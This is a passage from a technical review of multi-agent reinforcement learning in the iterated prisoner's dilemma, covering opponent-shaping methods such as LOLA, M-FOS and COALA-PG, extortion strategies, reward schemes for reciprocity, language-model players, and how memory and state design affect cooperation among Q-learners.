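A LOLA agent in Alice's place also considers Bob's learning. Her payoff rises by 1.11 per unit of q, and each unit of r adds 1.08 to Bob's incentive to help. If Bob's step size is 0.5, the second term is 1.11 × 1.08 × 0.5, or about 0.60. This outweighs the −0.09, so she learns to reciprocate more.

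In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round, and 81% of agents learned to play consistently with tit-for-tat. The figures fell to 0.83 and 66% when the agents estimated the update from sampled games instead of calculating it exactly. A LOLA agent also did better against a naive learner than a second naive learner did.

LOLA agents need to know their co-player's parameters. In Coins, a grid game that Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, pairs of LOLA agents that were given these parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. The share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from the co-player's behaviour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

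The rule also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when both players use it. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The results are worst in the game of chicken, where each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and each loses 100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents lost about 86 per round on average in this game, since each kept going straight to make the other swerve.

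Researchers tried to fix LOLA's problems in several later methods. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA addresses LOLA's inconsistent assumption about the co-player, and stable opponent shaping combines LOLA with a look-ahead rule that has better convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents another variant. These methods are now mostly of historical interest because researchers later found ways to influence a co-player without calculating its learning step.

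### Learning over many of the co-player's updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which looks further ahead by treating a co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move in this game is a complete strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma. After each move, the co-player updates its own strategy and M-FOS chooses again, aiming to maximise its total payoff over 100 updates.

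Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this long game, because the co-player's learning is now part of the environment. M-FOS does not need the co-player's learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma it takes the co-player's current strategy as input, but in Coins it takes only the record of play.

The table gives average scores, with 2 added to the published figures so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0.

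| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat. Once the learner has become cooperative, M-FOS alternates between taking an unfair share and defecting. The learner corrects its strategy too slowly to avoid being exploited, and ends up with less than it would get by always defecting.

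The evidence that M-FOS exploits LOLA is weaker than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm. With the other method, both players scored about 0.97, close to full cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated after a training schedule in which they first played only naive learners, then played each other more and more often until they played only each other. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because agents that train only against each other are unstable and depend heavily on their starting strategies. They did not explain why starting with naive learners should lead to cooperation.

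M-FOS uses one policy to choose strategies and another to play the game. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this design in Shaper, which uses a single policy with a memory that spans several games. Later work keeps the long memory but changes how the agent learns.

### Extortion

Extortion means taking an unfair share from a co-player that adapts. The extortioner makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one strategy can do this.

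Their example uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Alice cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only Bob defected, 7/26 after only she defected, and 0 after both defected. Whatever Bob does, Alice's long-run gain over the mutual defection payoff is three times his.

If Bob always defects, Alice soon stops cooperating, and both earn 1 per round. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. Bob then averages 7/11 × 3, or about 1.91, while Alice averages about 3.73. She gains 2.73 over mutual defection, and he gains 0.91. Bob earns the most by always cooperating, although he earns much less than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation.

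Alice doesn't need to observe any more than a grim trigger player does. Her advantage comes from choosing her strategy for its effect on what Bob learns. In simulations where Bob repeatedly made small changes to his strategy that raised his own score, he always ended up cooperating fully. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover a strategy of this kind, when it faced a co-player that computed its best reply after every change.

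Press and Dyson argue that only a player with a "theory of mind" can resist. If Bob realises that Alice can change her strategy, he may refuse to cooperate until she offers a fairer split. Refusing lowers his own payoff as well as hers, so it makes sense only if she can still respond to his refusal by changing her strategy. If her strategy is fixed, he can do no better than give in.

### From extortion to cooperation

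Extortion seems an unlikely route to cooperation, but Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that it explains why agents that influence each other's learning often cooperate. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent that anticipates its co-player's learning does best to extort a naive learner. This gives it a reason to abandon permanent defection, since a defector has nothing to offer in return for cooperation.
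2. When two extortioners meet, each one's strategy makes cooperation the other's best reply, so both learn to cooperate more.
3. A population that mixes naive learners with learning-aware agents supplies both pressures. Naive learners make defection unattractive, and other extortioners make extortion unattractive.

Press and Dyson's example illustrates the second step. If Alice and Bob both use the strategy above, each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so both earn 1. Either player could raise its payoff to 1.91 by cooperating fully, so two extortioners have a strong reason to move towards cooperation.

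Meulemans and colleagues tested each step in the prisoner's dilemma at b = 1, using memory-one strategies and exactly calculated payoffs. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners even if they began by always defecting. Two agents that had learned extortion this way began to cooperate when they played each other. In the third experiment, agents cooperated in mixed groups across 32 runs, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

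The last result is surprising because it means anticipating how others learn is not enough. A learning-aware agent discovers the value of reciprocity by watching a co-player's strategy change over several games. If all its co-players update as slowly as it does, it never sees such a change and faces the same problem as an ordinary independent learner.

The argument also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent calculates how to shape a naive learner, which it assumes starts from the other LOLA agent's strategy. When the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner still plays much like an extortioner, so both pressures are present. With many steps, the imagined learner moves too far from that strategy, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked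 many steps ahead, because each tried to extort the other.

COALA-PG is a learning rule for agents that have to learn from actual play. Naive learners usually update after a batch of games played in parallel, so a single action affects the update only slightly, but the update affects every later game in the batch. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with the later payoffs from all the parallel games. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. In a mixed population that included naive learners, groups of neural network agents trained with M-FOS's rule fell into defection, while groups trained with COALA-PG learned to cooperate with each other and still extorted the naive learners.

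The same pattern appeared in a two-player version of Clean Up, where players harvest apples but must also clean a river to keep the apples growing. They can also "zap" each other to freeze the other player for a while. COALA-PG agents zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods did, and they divided the cleaning more fairly. When they played with naive learners, COALA-PG agents left more of the cleaning to them.

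### Cooperation without built-in learning awareness

COALA-PG still requires the designer to separate fast naive learners from slow learning-aware ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one kind of agent could fill both roles. The agents use sequence models, neural networks that base each choice on the whole record of a game so far. Such a network can adapt to a co-player within a game while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Training updates the weights between games.

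Each game lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player whose five probabilities of cooperating were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent could infer which kind of player it faced only from the co-player's moves.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard method in which each agent improves its own expected payoff and treats other agents as part of the environment. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the action with the higher simulated payoff. PPI agents started with a network trained on 200,000 games between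 random memory-one players, then went through 30 phases of play and retraining.

Both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents across 10 runs with different random seeds. Neither includes a rule for shaping co-players or an explicit model of how they learn.

Two further experiments changed the training conditions, and both led to mutual defection. In one, the agent was told at the start of each game who its co-player was, through either the exact probabilities of a memory-one player or a signal that the co-player was another learning agent. In the other, the agent trained only against another learning agent.

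| Training condition | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Random memory-one players in half of the games, identities hidden | Cooperation |
| Random memory-one players in half of the games, identities revealed | Defection |
| No random memory-one players | Defection |

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the three-step argument in stages. They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. The agent learned to identify a new co-player's strategy during the game and to move towards the best reply.

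They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25.

In the last stage, two extortioners played each other while both kept learning. Each got the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change. PPI agents reached cooperation this way. A2C agents also moved towards it, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The evidence for this stage is therefore stronger for PPI than for A2C, even though agents trained with either method cooperated in the full experiment.

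### Why more information led to defection

In the experiment with revealed identities, knowing who they were playing made agents defect, even though they also knew everything that the cooperative agents knew. This result counts against the simple claim that more information about co-players produces more cooperation.

Because the agent isn't told which of the two kinds of co-player it faces, it needs a single strategy that works against both. It has to watch how its co-player responds and adapt, which makes it open to extortion. The co-player can gain by rewarding the agent for cooperating, and the agent can influence the co-player in the same way.

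An agent that knows its co-player's identity can learn a separate reply to each memory-one player and another for learning agents, so it does not have to adapt during a game. Its games against learning agents then resemble those in the experiment without random players, where agents have not learned to adapt during a game and cannot gain by shaping one another. This would explain why both experiments ended in defection.

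The agents saw every move by both players in all three conditions, so the result does not show that hiding co-players' actions improves cooperation. Agents needed to see those actions to cooperate, because they could not otherwise have identified their co-player's strategy. The information that harmed cooperation was a label that made this inference unnecessary. The experiment without random players also supports the conclusion that a full record of up to 100 rounds is of little use to agents whose training gives them no reason to interpret it.

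*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar finding for large language models. An agent given a summary of all the interactions so far in an episode could shape its co-player only if it also learned from payoffs over a horizon that included the co-player's updates.

Weis and colleagues tested only one game, with two players and small networks. Because the game had a fixed length of 100 rounds, cooperation could in principle unravel from the last round backwards, but they consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end. They also drew the random players from a single distribution, so it is unknown whether a different mixture of co-players would provide the same incentive to adapt.

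### A reward for returning influence

A different approach is to reward agents directly for reciprocating. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes agents called Reciprocators, which receive an additional reward for treating a co-player as it has treated them. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that reciprocating learners could improve outcomes for selfish co-players in two- and five-player games.

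A Reciprocator estimates how much each of the co-player's actions raised or lowered its own expected payoff, compared with what the co-player would do on average. It estimates its own influence on the co-player in the same way. It then keeps a running balance:

new balance = old balance + co-player's influence − own influence

extra reward = old balance × own influence

The Reciprocator earns the extra reward by harming a co-player whose balance is negative, meaning it has done more harm than good, and by helping one whose balance is positive. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own influence brings the balance back toward zero, so one defection does not lead to endless punishment.

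In the one-parameter game at b = 0.2, suppose Alice is a Reciprocator, she and Bob each cooperate half the time, and later rounds don't matter. Each player's cooperation then has an influence of 0.6 on the other, and each defection an influence of −0.6. If Alice cooperates while Bob defects, her balance becomes −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2. Defecting in the next round then adds −1.2 × −0.6 = 0.72 to her reward, and cooperating subtracts the same amount. If Bob cooperates in that round while Alice defects, the balance returns to 0.

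Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma at b = 1. Against a naive learner, the Reciprocator scored 0.97 and the learner 0.94, both close to the score for full cooperation. M-FOS gained only a small advantage over a Reciprocator, 1.02 to 0.94. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, while Foerster and colleagues reported roughly 2 points for LOLA agents that had to model their opponents.

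Cooperation with a naive learner was less steady when the agents learned from sampled games. Once the learner cooperated predictably, its actions matched what the Reciprocator expected, so their measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner. As the learner responded by defecting more, the additional reward brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

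Reciprocators are weak evidence about what observation alone can achieve, because they are rewarded for more than their own payoff. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both players the additional reward could be seen as turning the dilemma into a cooperative game, but reply that the reward favours reciprocity rather than cooperation as such, since it also encourages punishment.

### Language models as players

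Language models start these games with habits learned from human text, and many begin by cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this would keep them from learning to defect. They trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games, and all of the models became greedy.

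The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma under another name, with the actions labelled A and B so that the models could not simply recall advice about it. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. The third, Trust-and-Split, let the two players exchange messages before proposing how to divide a set of coins. Each player had private information that determined how much it valued the coins.

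The greedy agents could also exploit a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning effort set low, because it cooperated too readily and did not protect itself. A model that is initially willing to cooperate therefore still needs a strategy that responds to defection.

Piche and colleagues then trained models with advantage alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is the difference between the payoff it leads to and the payoff the player would expect on average. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage alignment adds a second term:

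weight on an action = own advantage + βγ × co-player's advantage × discounted sum of own past advantages

The number β sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the co-player. If it has done worse, training reinforces actions that hurt the co-player. The sum resembles a Reciprocator's balance, but advantage alignment arrives at it by assuming that the co-player will favour actions with higher long-run value and deriving how the agent can benefit from influencing those values.

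The resulting models earned higher joint payoffs than the greedy ones in all three games and still punished greedy co-players. When a new agent trained against a fixed copy of such a model, the copy led the agent towards cooperation, and the agent did not learn to exploit the copy.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes a case in which one language model learned to shape another in a way that hurt the other. The two played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both cooperated often at first. The shaper then defected more often, held its cooperation at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and finally cooperated even less. The other model ended up with an average payoff of 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

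### Cost and assumptions about co-players

The early shaping methods were too computationally demanding for large models. Piche and colleagues point out that LOLA's computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. M-FOS avoids that calculation but requires observing many complete courses of learning. Zhou and colleagues add that it must repeatedly reset its co-players to their starting strategies, which is unrealistic if those co-players belong to someone else.

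The objection about computation mostly doesn't apply to more recent methods. Advantage alignment changes only the weights in an ordinary training update, and Weis and colleagues use no special shaping calculation. But advantage alignment needs the co-player's advantages during training, so the developer must have access to both players' rewards, though the trained model doesn't need this access when it plays.

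A second objection is that shaping works only if the agent is right about how its co-player learns. LOLA agents assume the co-player is a naive learner, but a real co-player may use a different learning rule or not learn at all. Defenders can reply that later agents infer how their co-players behave from the record of play. COALA-PG agents are not given their co-players' identities or learning rules, and the agents trained by Weis and colleagues use no fixed definition of a learner.

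This reply replaces an assumption about the agent with one about its training. Groups of learning-aware agents cooperated only when naive learners were present, and sequence models cooperated only when they also played with random players. In both cases, the designer chose the mix of players. Weis and colleagues expect that language models may encounter enough variety in training for the same mechanism to work without such a choice. But Piche and colleagues' models had already learned from highly varied human text, and they became greedy once ordinary reinforcement learning began.

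### When shaping becomes exploitation

An agent that can lead others to cooperate can also take advantage of them. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit co-players when it trains against naive learners, but learns to reciprocate when it trains against itself. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents with more computing power could routinely exploit simpler ones.

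The weaker player may still benefit. Bob earns 1.91 under extortion but only 1 from mutual defection, and naive learners in two-player Clean Up earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by earlier methods. However, M-FOS and the language model that learned to shape its opponent both left their co-players worse off than mutual defection would have.

Another reply comes from evolutionary theory. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) finds that generous strategies replace extortioners in all but very small populations. A generous player takes the larger share of the loss when a pair doesn't fully cooperate. In a large population, extortioners often meet each other and earn nothing from it. This result is of little help to a learner that plays repeatedly with a single extortioner, because two players are a very small population.

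Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which extortionate computer players earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. By the end, more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

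The best defence against exploitation is to withdraw cooperation when a co-player gives too little in return. Reciprocators and models trained with advantage alignment do this, and they lost little or nothing to exploiters in tests by Zhou and colleagues and Piche and colleagues. The COALA-PG agents that cooperated with each other still extorted naive learners, which lack this defence.

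## Does more information about co-players produce more cooperation?

Weis and colleagues' agents defected when a label identified their co-player. That result does not show whether a fuller record of co-players' actions produces more cooperation. To test this, a study would have to change only what learners record, and few studies come close to doing so.

### Whose action to record

Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest comparison. Two Q-learners play the one-parameter prisoner's dilemma with the typical settings of α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Every player has a table with two rows and four entries, so the designs differ only in whose last action the rows record:

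- In the co-player-only design, each player records the other's last action.
- In the own-action design, each player records its own last action.
- In the mixed design, one player (call her Alice) records her own last action, and the other (Bob) also records Alice's. Nobody records Bob's.

Players who saw only their co-player did worst. Their cooperation was unstable even at small b, and as b grew they settled on mutual defection. At b = 0.2, no combination of learning rate and discount factor produced cooperation.

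Players who saw only their own actions sustained cooperation much better. Mutual cooperation was stable for b up to about 0.22. Between about 0.22 and 0.32, some pairs settled on cooperation and others on defection, depending on their initial Q-tables. Above 0.32, all pairs defected.

Mixed pairs kept jumping between full cooperation and full defection. At b = 0.3 their cooperation rate was about 0.25, which is roughly the share of time a mixed pair spent cooperating. The rate for own-action pairs was lower, at 0.15, but each of those pairs stayed where it settled, so their rate is roughly the share of pairs that settled on cooperation.

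Zheng and colleagues conclude that the mixed design makes cooperation emerge faster and more robustly. Mixed pairs did reach full cooperation in about a tenth of the time own-action pairs needed, and they cooperated over a wider range of learning rates and discount factors. However, own-action pairs cooperated more whenever b was below about 0.26, and their cooperation did not repeatedly collapse.

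Each state in this study holds a single action, so the designs differ in the kind of information, not the amount. The result still counts against observing co-players, because learners did better when they recorded their own action than when they recorded their co-player's.

### Why recording only the co-player fails

According to Zheng and colleagues, the co-player-only design fails partly because players cannot directly determine their own state.

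Suppose Alice defects in round 1 and Bob retaliates in round 2. Alice's update for round 1 combines her payoff with the value of her next state, which is Bob's action in round 1. They chose their actions simultaneously, so she would have entered the same state if she had cooperated. Bob's retaliation lowers her payoff in round 2, whatever she does then, so she attributes the loss to her round 2 action instead of the defection that provoked it.

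In general, the difference between a learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting tends towards

−b + γ × (value of the state after cooperating − value of the state after defecting)

For a co-player-only learner, the two next states are the same on average, as long as both players' tables stay fixed. The bracket is then zero, and cooperating looks worse by b in both rows, as it does to a memoryless learner. This follows from the update rule, but the simulations did not test it directly. It implies that a co-player-only learner, which can react to its co-player but cannot learn that its co-player reacts to it, should learn to defect even against a fixed tit-for-tat player, although permanent cooperation would earn it more.

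The brief cooperation at small b probably comes from uneven updating, as it does for memoryless learners. In Zheng and colleagues' account, two players who start by cooperating occasionally try defecting, and their estimate of its value rises until one of them defects whenever the other has cooperated. The other player keeps cooperating for a while, then begins to defect too, and the roles reverse. Eventually neither tends to cooperate, whether the other has cooperated or defected.

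### How own-action learners reach cooperation

An own-action learner's next state is the action it has just taken, so the bracket can be nonzero and can favour cooperation even though the co-player is not reacting. Two players who learn together tend to cooperate at the same times, so the row for "I cooperated" can end up with a high value. The learner then credits its own cooperation with payoffs that came from its co-player's cooperation.

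Pairs that start near mutual cooperation reach it quickly, but pairs that start with mutual defection take much longer. Players earn nothing from mutual defection, so the estimated advantage of defecting shrinks, and occasionally one player tries cooperating. But a lone cooperator loses b, while the other player earns 1 + b and becomes more inclined to defect.

The pair escapes mutual defection only when both players explore cooperation in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds at ε = 0.01. Both players then earn 1 and start to cooperate after rounds in which they defected, but they still defect after rounds in which they cooperated. Exploitation and punishment then alternate for a while, during which first one player and then the other also learns to cooperate after cooperating.

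### Why mixed pairs keep collapsing

In the mixed design, Alice's next state is her own action and Bob's play depends on it, so she can learn that cooperating brings cooperation. Bob's next state is also Alice's action, which he cannot affect in the same round. Zheng and colleagues trace a typical run at b = 0.2, in which Bob is initially willing to cooperate only after Alice has cooperated:

1. Mutual defection pays nothing, so Alice starts to cooperate after she has defected. She and Bob then take turns exploiting each other.
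2. While exploring, Alice cooperates twice in a row. She earns 1 and Bob remains willing to cooperate, so she learns to keep cooperating, and so does he.
3. Bob explores defection and earns 1.2. The recorded state does not change, because both tables record only Alice's action. He begins to exploit her, and she tolerates it for a while.
4. Alice's estimate for cooperating falls until she defects every other round. Bob gains less from exploiting her and returns to cooperation.
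5. Bob exploits her again from time to time. Each time she punishes him, her estimate for returning to cooperation after a defection falls a little. Eventually she stops returning, and both players defect.

Cooperation averages more than 0.8 before the collapse. To rebuild it, both players must again explore cooperation in the same round.

Alice has a reason to cooperate because her actions are recorded, but Bob, whose actions are not, exploits her. She punishes him only by gradually changing her estimates, so he can defect many times before she responds.

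### Whether own-action cooperation is an equilibrium

Players may still need to observe each other, even though own-action learners can cooperate stably. Usui and Ueda's analysis showed that none of the cooperative strategies available to these learners is a best reply to itself. Zheng and colleagues do not test whether a player could exploit this, but their design implies that one could.

If Alice faces a frozen copy of Bob, which no longer learns, she gains b in every round by defecting, because her actions don't affect the copy's. When b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, always defecting against a copy that always cooperates is worth 12, while always cooperating is worth 10.

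It is harder to explain why cooperation survives while both players are learning. Zheng and colleagues point out that after a player defects, it acts from the "I defected" row of its table, which favours cooperation, so it immediately cooperates again. This explains why a single exploratory defection does no damage, but not why players fail to learn that such defections increase their return. Against a co-player that always cooperates, defecting once and then always cooperating has a return of 1.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout.

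Own-action cooperation probably depends on the co-player's learning. If Alice begins to defect regularly, Bob's estimate of the value of cooperating falls and he defects too, which makes defecting less valuable for both. This cooperation would then resemble the spontaneous coupling between memoryless learners, and would be similarly weak against a co-player that does not learn in the same way.

### Recording both actions

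The joint state combines the actions used separately in the two one-action designs. Ding and colleagues studied it with the same learning rate, discount factor and final exploration rate.

| Design | Own action in the state | Co-player's action in the state | Outcome at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player-only | Yes for neither player | Yes for both | No lasting cooperation |
| Own-action | Yes for both | Yes for neither | Stable cooperation, but not an equilibrium |
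| Mixed | Yes for Alice | Yes for Bob | Jumps between cooperation and defection |
| Joint | Yes for both | Yes for both | High cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift |

A learner needs its own action in the state to connect what it does with how its co-player responds, and it needs the co-player's action to respond to what the co-player does. Learners that see only the co-player's action fail to cooperate, but they succeed when their own action is added to the state. Adding the co-player's action to a state with only the learner's own action increases cooperation less at b = 0.2, where cooperation is already high, but it makes cooperation an equilibrium.

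The comparison is close but not exact, because the joint-state table has twice as many entries and the two studies used different initial values and exploration schedules. Ding and colleagues also kept b at 0.2, so their results do not show whether joint-state learners still cooperate at values of b where own-action learners have stopped cooperating.

### More neighbours

The amount of information can vary more widely in a population. Ku and colleagues placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square lattice and gave each one its k nearest players as neighbours, with k from 1 to 12. Each learner played the prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours at b = 0.1, received the average payoff, and recorded how many neighbours cooperated. The simulations ran for two million rounds.

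Cooperation rose with k up to k = 3 and then declined. Ku and colleagues also used scale-free networks, in which most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. Cooperation on these networks peaked at k = 4, and the hubs almost always defected. Imitation models usually predict the opposite, that hubs sustain cooperation among the other players.

Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. Their evidence is how long players on the lattice kept to one action:

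- At k = 1, players defected almost all the time and changed action in only about 2% of rounds, which Ku and colleagues put down to exploration.
- At k = 2, a run of cooperation lasted about 8 rounds and a run of defection about 20. Players changed action in 8.9% of rounds.
- At k = 3, the runs lasted about 6 and 15 rounds.
- At k = 12, players cooperated for only one round at a time and changed action in 14% of rounds, so they had not settled on defection either.

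The explanation fits the extremes well, but the average run lengths do not explain why cooperation peaks at k = 3. Runs of 8 and 20 rounds imply cooperation about 29% of the time, and so do runs of 6 and 15. Because these averages are rounded and cover players who may behave very differently, they cannot show whether players cooperate more with two neighbours or three. Ku and colleagues made a more direct comparison between players with the same proportion of cooperating neighbours. In almost every case, those with three neighbours were the most likely to prefer cooperation.

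The effect of the learning rate also suggests that large neighbourhoods are hard to learn from. A higher rate reduced the best cooperation levels at small k but increased cooperation at large k. With twelve neighbours, players rarely or never see many of the thirteen possible counts, so it helps to learn more from each experience. If incomplete learning causes the decline, the k at which cooperation peaks may depend on how long the simulation runs.

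Ku and colleagues also offer a theory that reproduces the peak by calculating how often players are in each state. However, the theory takes the share of players who prefer cooperation in each state from the simulations, so it shows how those preferences add up to the overall level of cooperation, but not why they are strongest at k = 3.

### What else changes with the number of neighbours

Ku and colleagues treat k as a measure of information, but k also sets the number of games in each round and the size of the table. A player with twelve neighbours has to fill in 26 entries, compared with 8 for a player with three.

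More neighbours also reduce the reward for reciprocity. Payoffs are averaged over neighbours, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per round however many neighbours the player has. If this leads one of k neighbours to cooperate in the next round, the player gains 1.1/k, which is 1.1 with one neighbour, 0.37 with three and 0.09 with twelve. With twelve neighbours, a player must get at least two of them to cooperate to gain overall. Cooperation could therefore decline at large k even if players had no trouble using the information.

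Imitation models, in which players have no table to fill in, show a similar peak. Ku and colleagues note that the usual explanation is that large neighbourhoods break up the compact clusters in which cooperators protect each other. They see no such clusters among their own learners, so the causes probably differ. But the imitation results show that cooperation can peak at a moderate number of neighbours for reasons other than too much information.

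Another limitation is that the state leaves out the player's own action. The neighbours choose at the same time as the player, so the player's next state is the same whether it cooperates or defects, and the argument about co-player-only learners applies here too. Cooperating should therefore look worse by about b in every state. Ku and colleagues do find that the average player preferred defection in every state, even at k = 3 and k = 4, and that overall cooperation was modest at its best. Players who also recorded their own action might make better use of a larger neighbourhood.

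This also makes the effect of the discount factor, γ, harder to interpret. Lowering γ reduced cooperation, which was negligible for every k when γ was 0.7 or below. Ku and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires a long-term perspective. But a high γ also makes memoryless learners slower to discover that defection earns a higher reward, and it may do the same here.

### Responding to the neighbourhood's results

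A learner can also use information about its neighbours to judge its own actions. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, using aspiration learners that follow the Bush–Mosteller rule. "Local" players respond only to their own performance, while "global" players respond to a stimulus from their whole neighbourhood. Global players were decisive for cooperation, which local players failed to sustain. The global players encouraged their neighbours to cooperate conditionally, and clusters of cooperators formed with stronger boundaries.

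In this result, the neighbourhood affects both what a player knows when it chooses and what reinforces its actions. A player that is satisfied when its neighbourhood does well has something close to a social motive. The result therefore does not show that players reinforced only by their own payoffs would cooperate more if they had more information about their co-players.

The minority game is a clearer example of information helping, although it involves coordination rather than cooperation. Players choose between two options, such as going to a bar or staying at home, and those who make the less popular choice win. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review reports that attendance fluctuated widely when early learners recorded only their own actions. Learners who recorded how many people went last time could coordinate optimally, provided they explored moderately and valued both past experience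 and future rewards. They needed only this total, not a detailed record of each player.

### Longer memories

Learners can also remember more rounds. A round of a two-player game has four possible outcomes, so a learner that remembers both players' actions over n rounds needs 4ⁿ states, and the number of possible strategies grows much faster than the number of states.

| Rounds remembered | States | Entries in the Q-table | Deterministic strategies |
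|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | About 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

Sandholm and Crites found in 1996 that Q-learners with longer histories did better against each other. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, Ueda (2021) studied theoretically what a second round of memory adds. As in the earlier analysis of memory-one strategies, the players take turns learning the best reply to each other. There are too many memory-two strategies to check one by one, so Ueda derived a condition that every symmetric equilibrium must meet and proved that three strategies form such equilibria.

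Two of the three strategies are delayed versions of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. They respond to what happened two rounds ago and ignore the last round. The third, all-or-none, cooperates only if the two players' choices matched in each of the last two rounds. If one of two all-or-none players defects alone, both defect for the next two rounds and then return to cooperation.

The table gives the discount factor that each strategy requires in the one-parameter game.

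| Strategy | Rounds remembered | Required γ | At b = 0.2 | At b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | Above b/(1 + b) | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Delayed grim trigger | 2 | Above √(b/(1 + b)) | 0.408 | 0.707 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | Above b | 0.2 | Impossible |
| Delayed win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | Above √b | 0.447 | Impossible |
| All-or-none | 2 | Above (√(1 + 4b) − 1)/2 | 0.171 | 0.618 |

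A longer memory is useful because it allows a longer but still limited punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defector for only one round, which is too little at b = 1. All-or-none makes the defector lose 1 in each of the next two rounds, which is enough if γ + γ² is greater than b. It can therefore sustain cooperation at b = 1 without the permanent punishment that grim trigger uses.

The delayed strategies show that extra memory does not always help, since both require more patience than the originals. Ueda also proves that an equilibrium between players with short memories remains one when both can learn strategies with longer memories. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore remains an equilibrium, but so does always defect, even though a longer memory adds ways to cooperate.

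### A memory-two strategy that a learner found

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, used Q-learning to search the memory-two strategies. The strategy they found, which they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity, is close to tit-for-tat. The player copies its co-player's last action, except that it cooperates after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection and forgives a co-player who defects in the first round.

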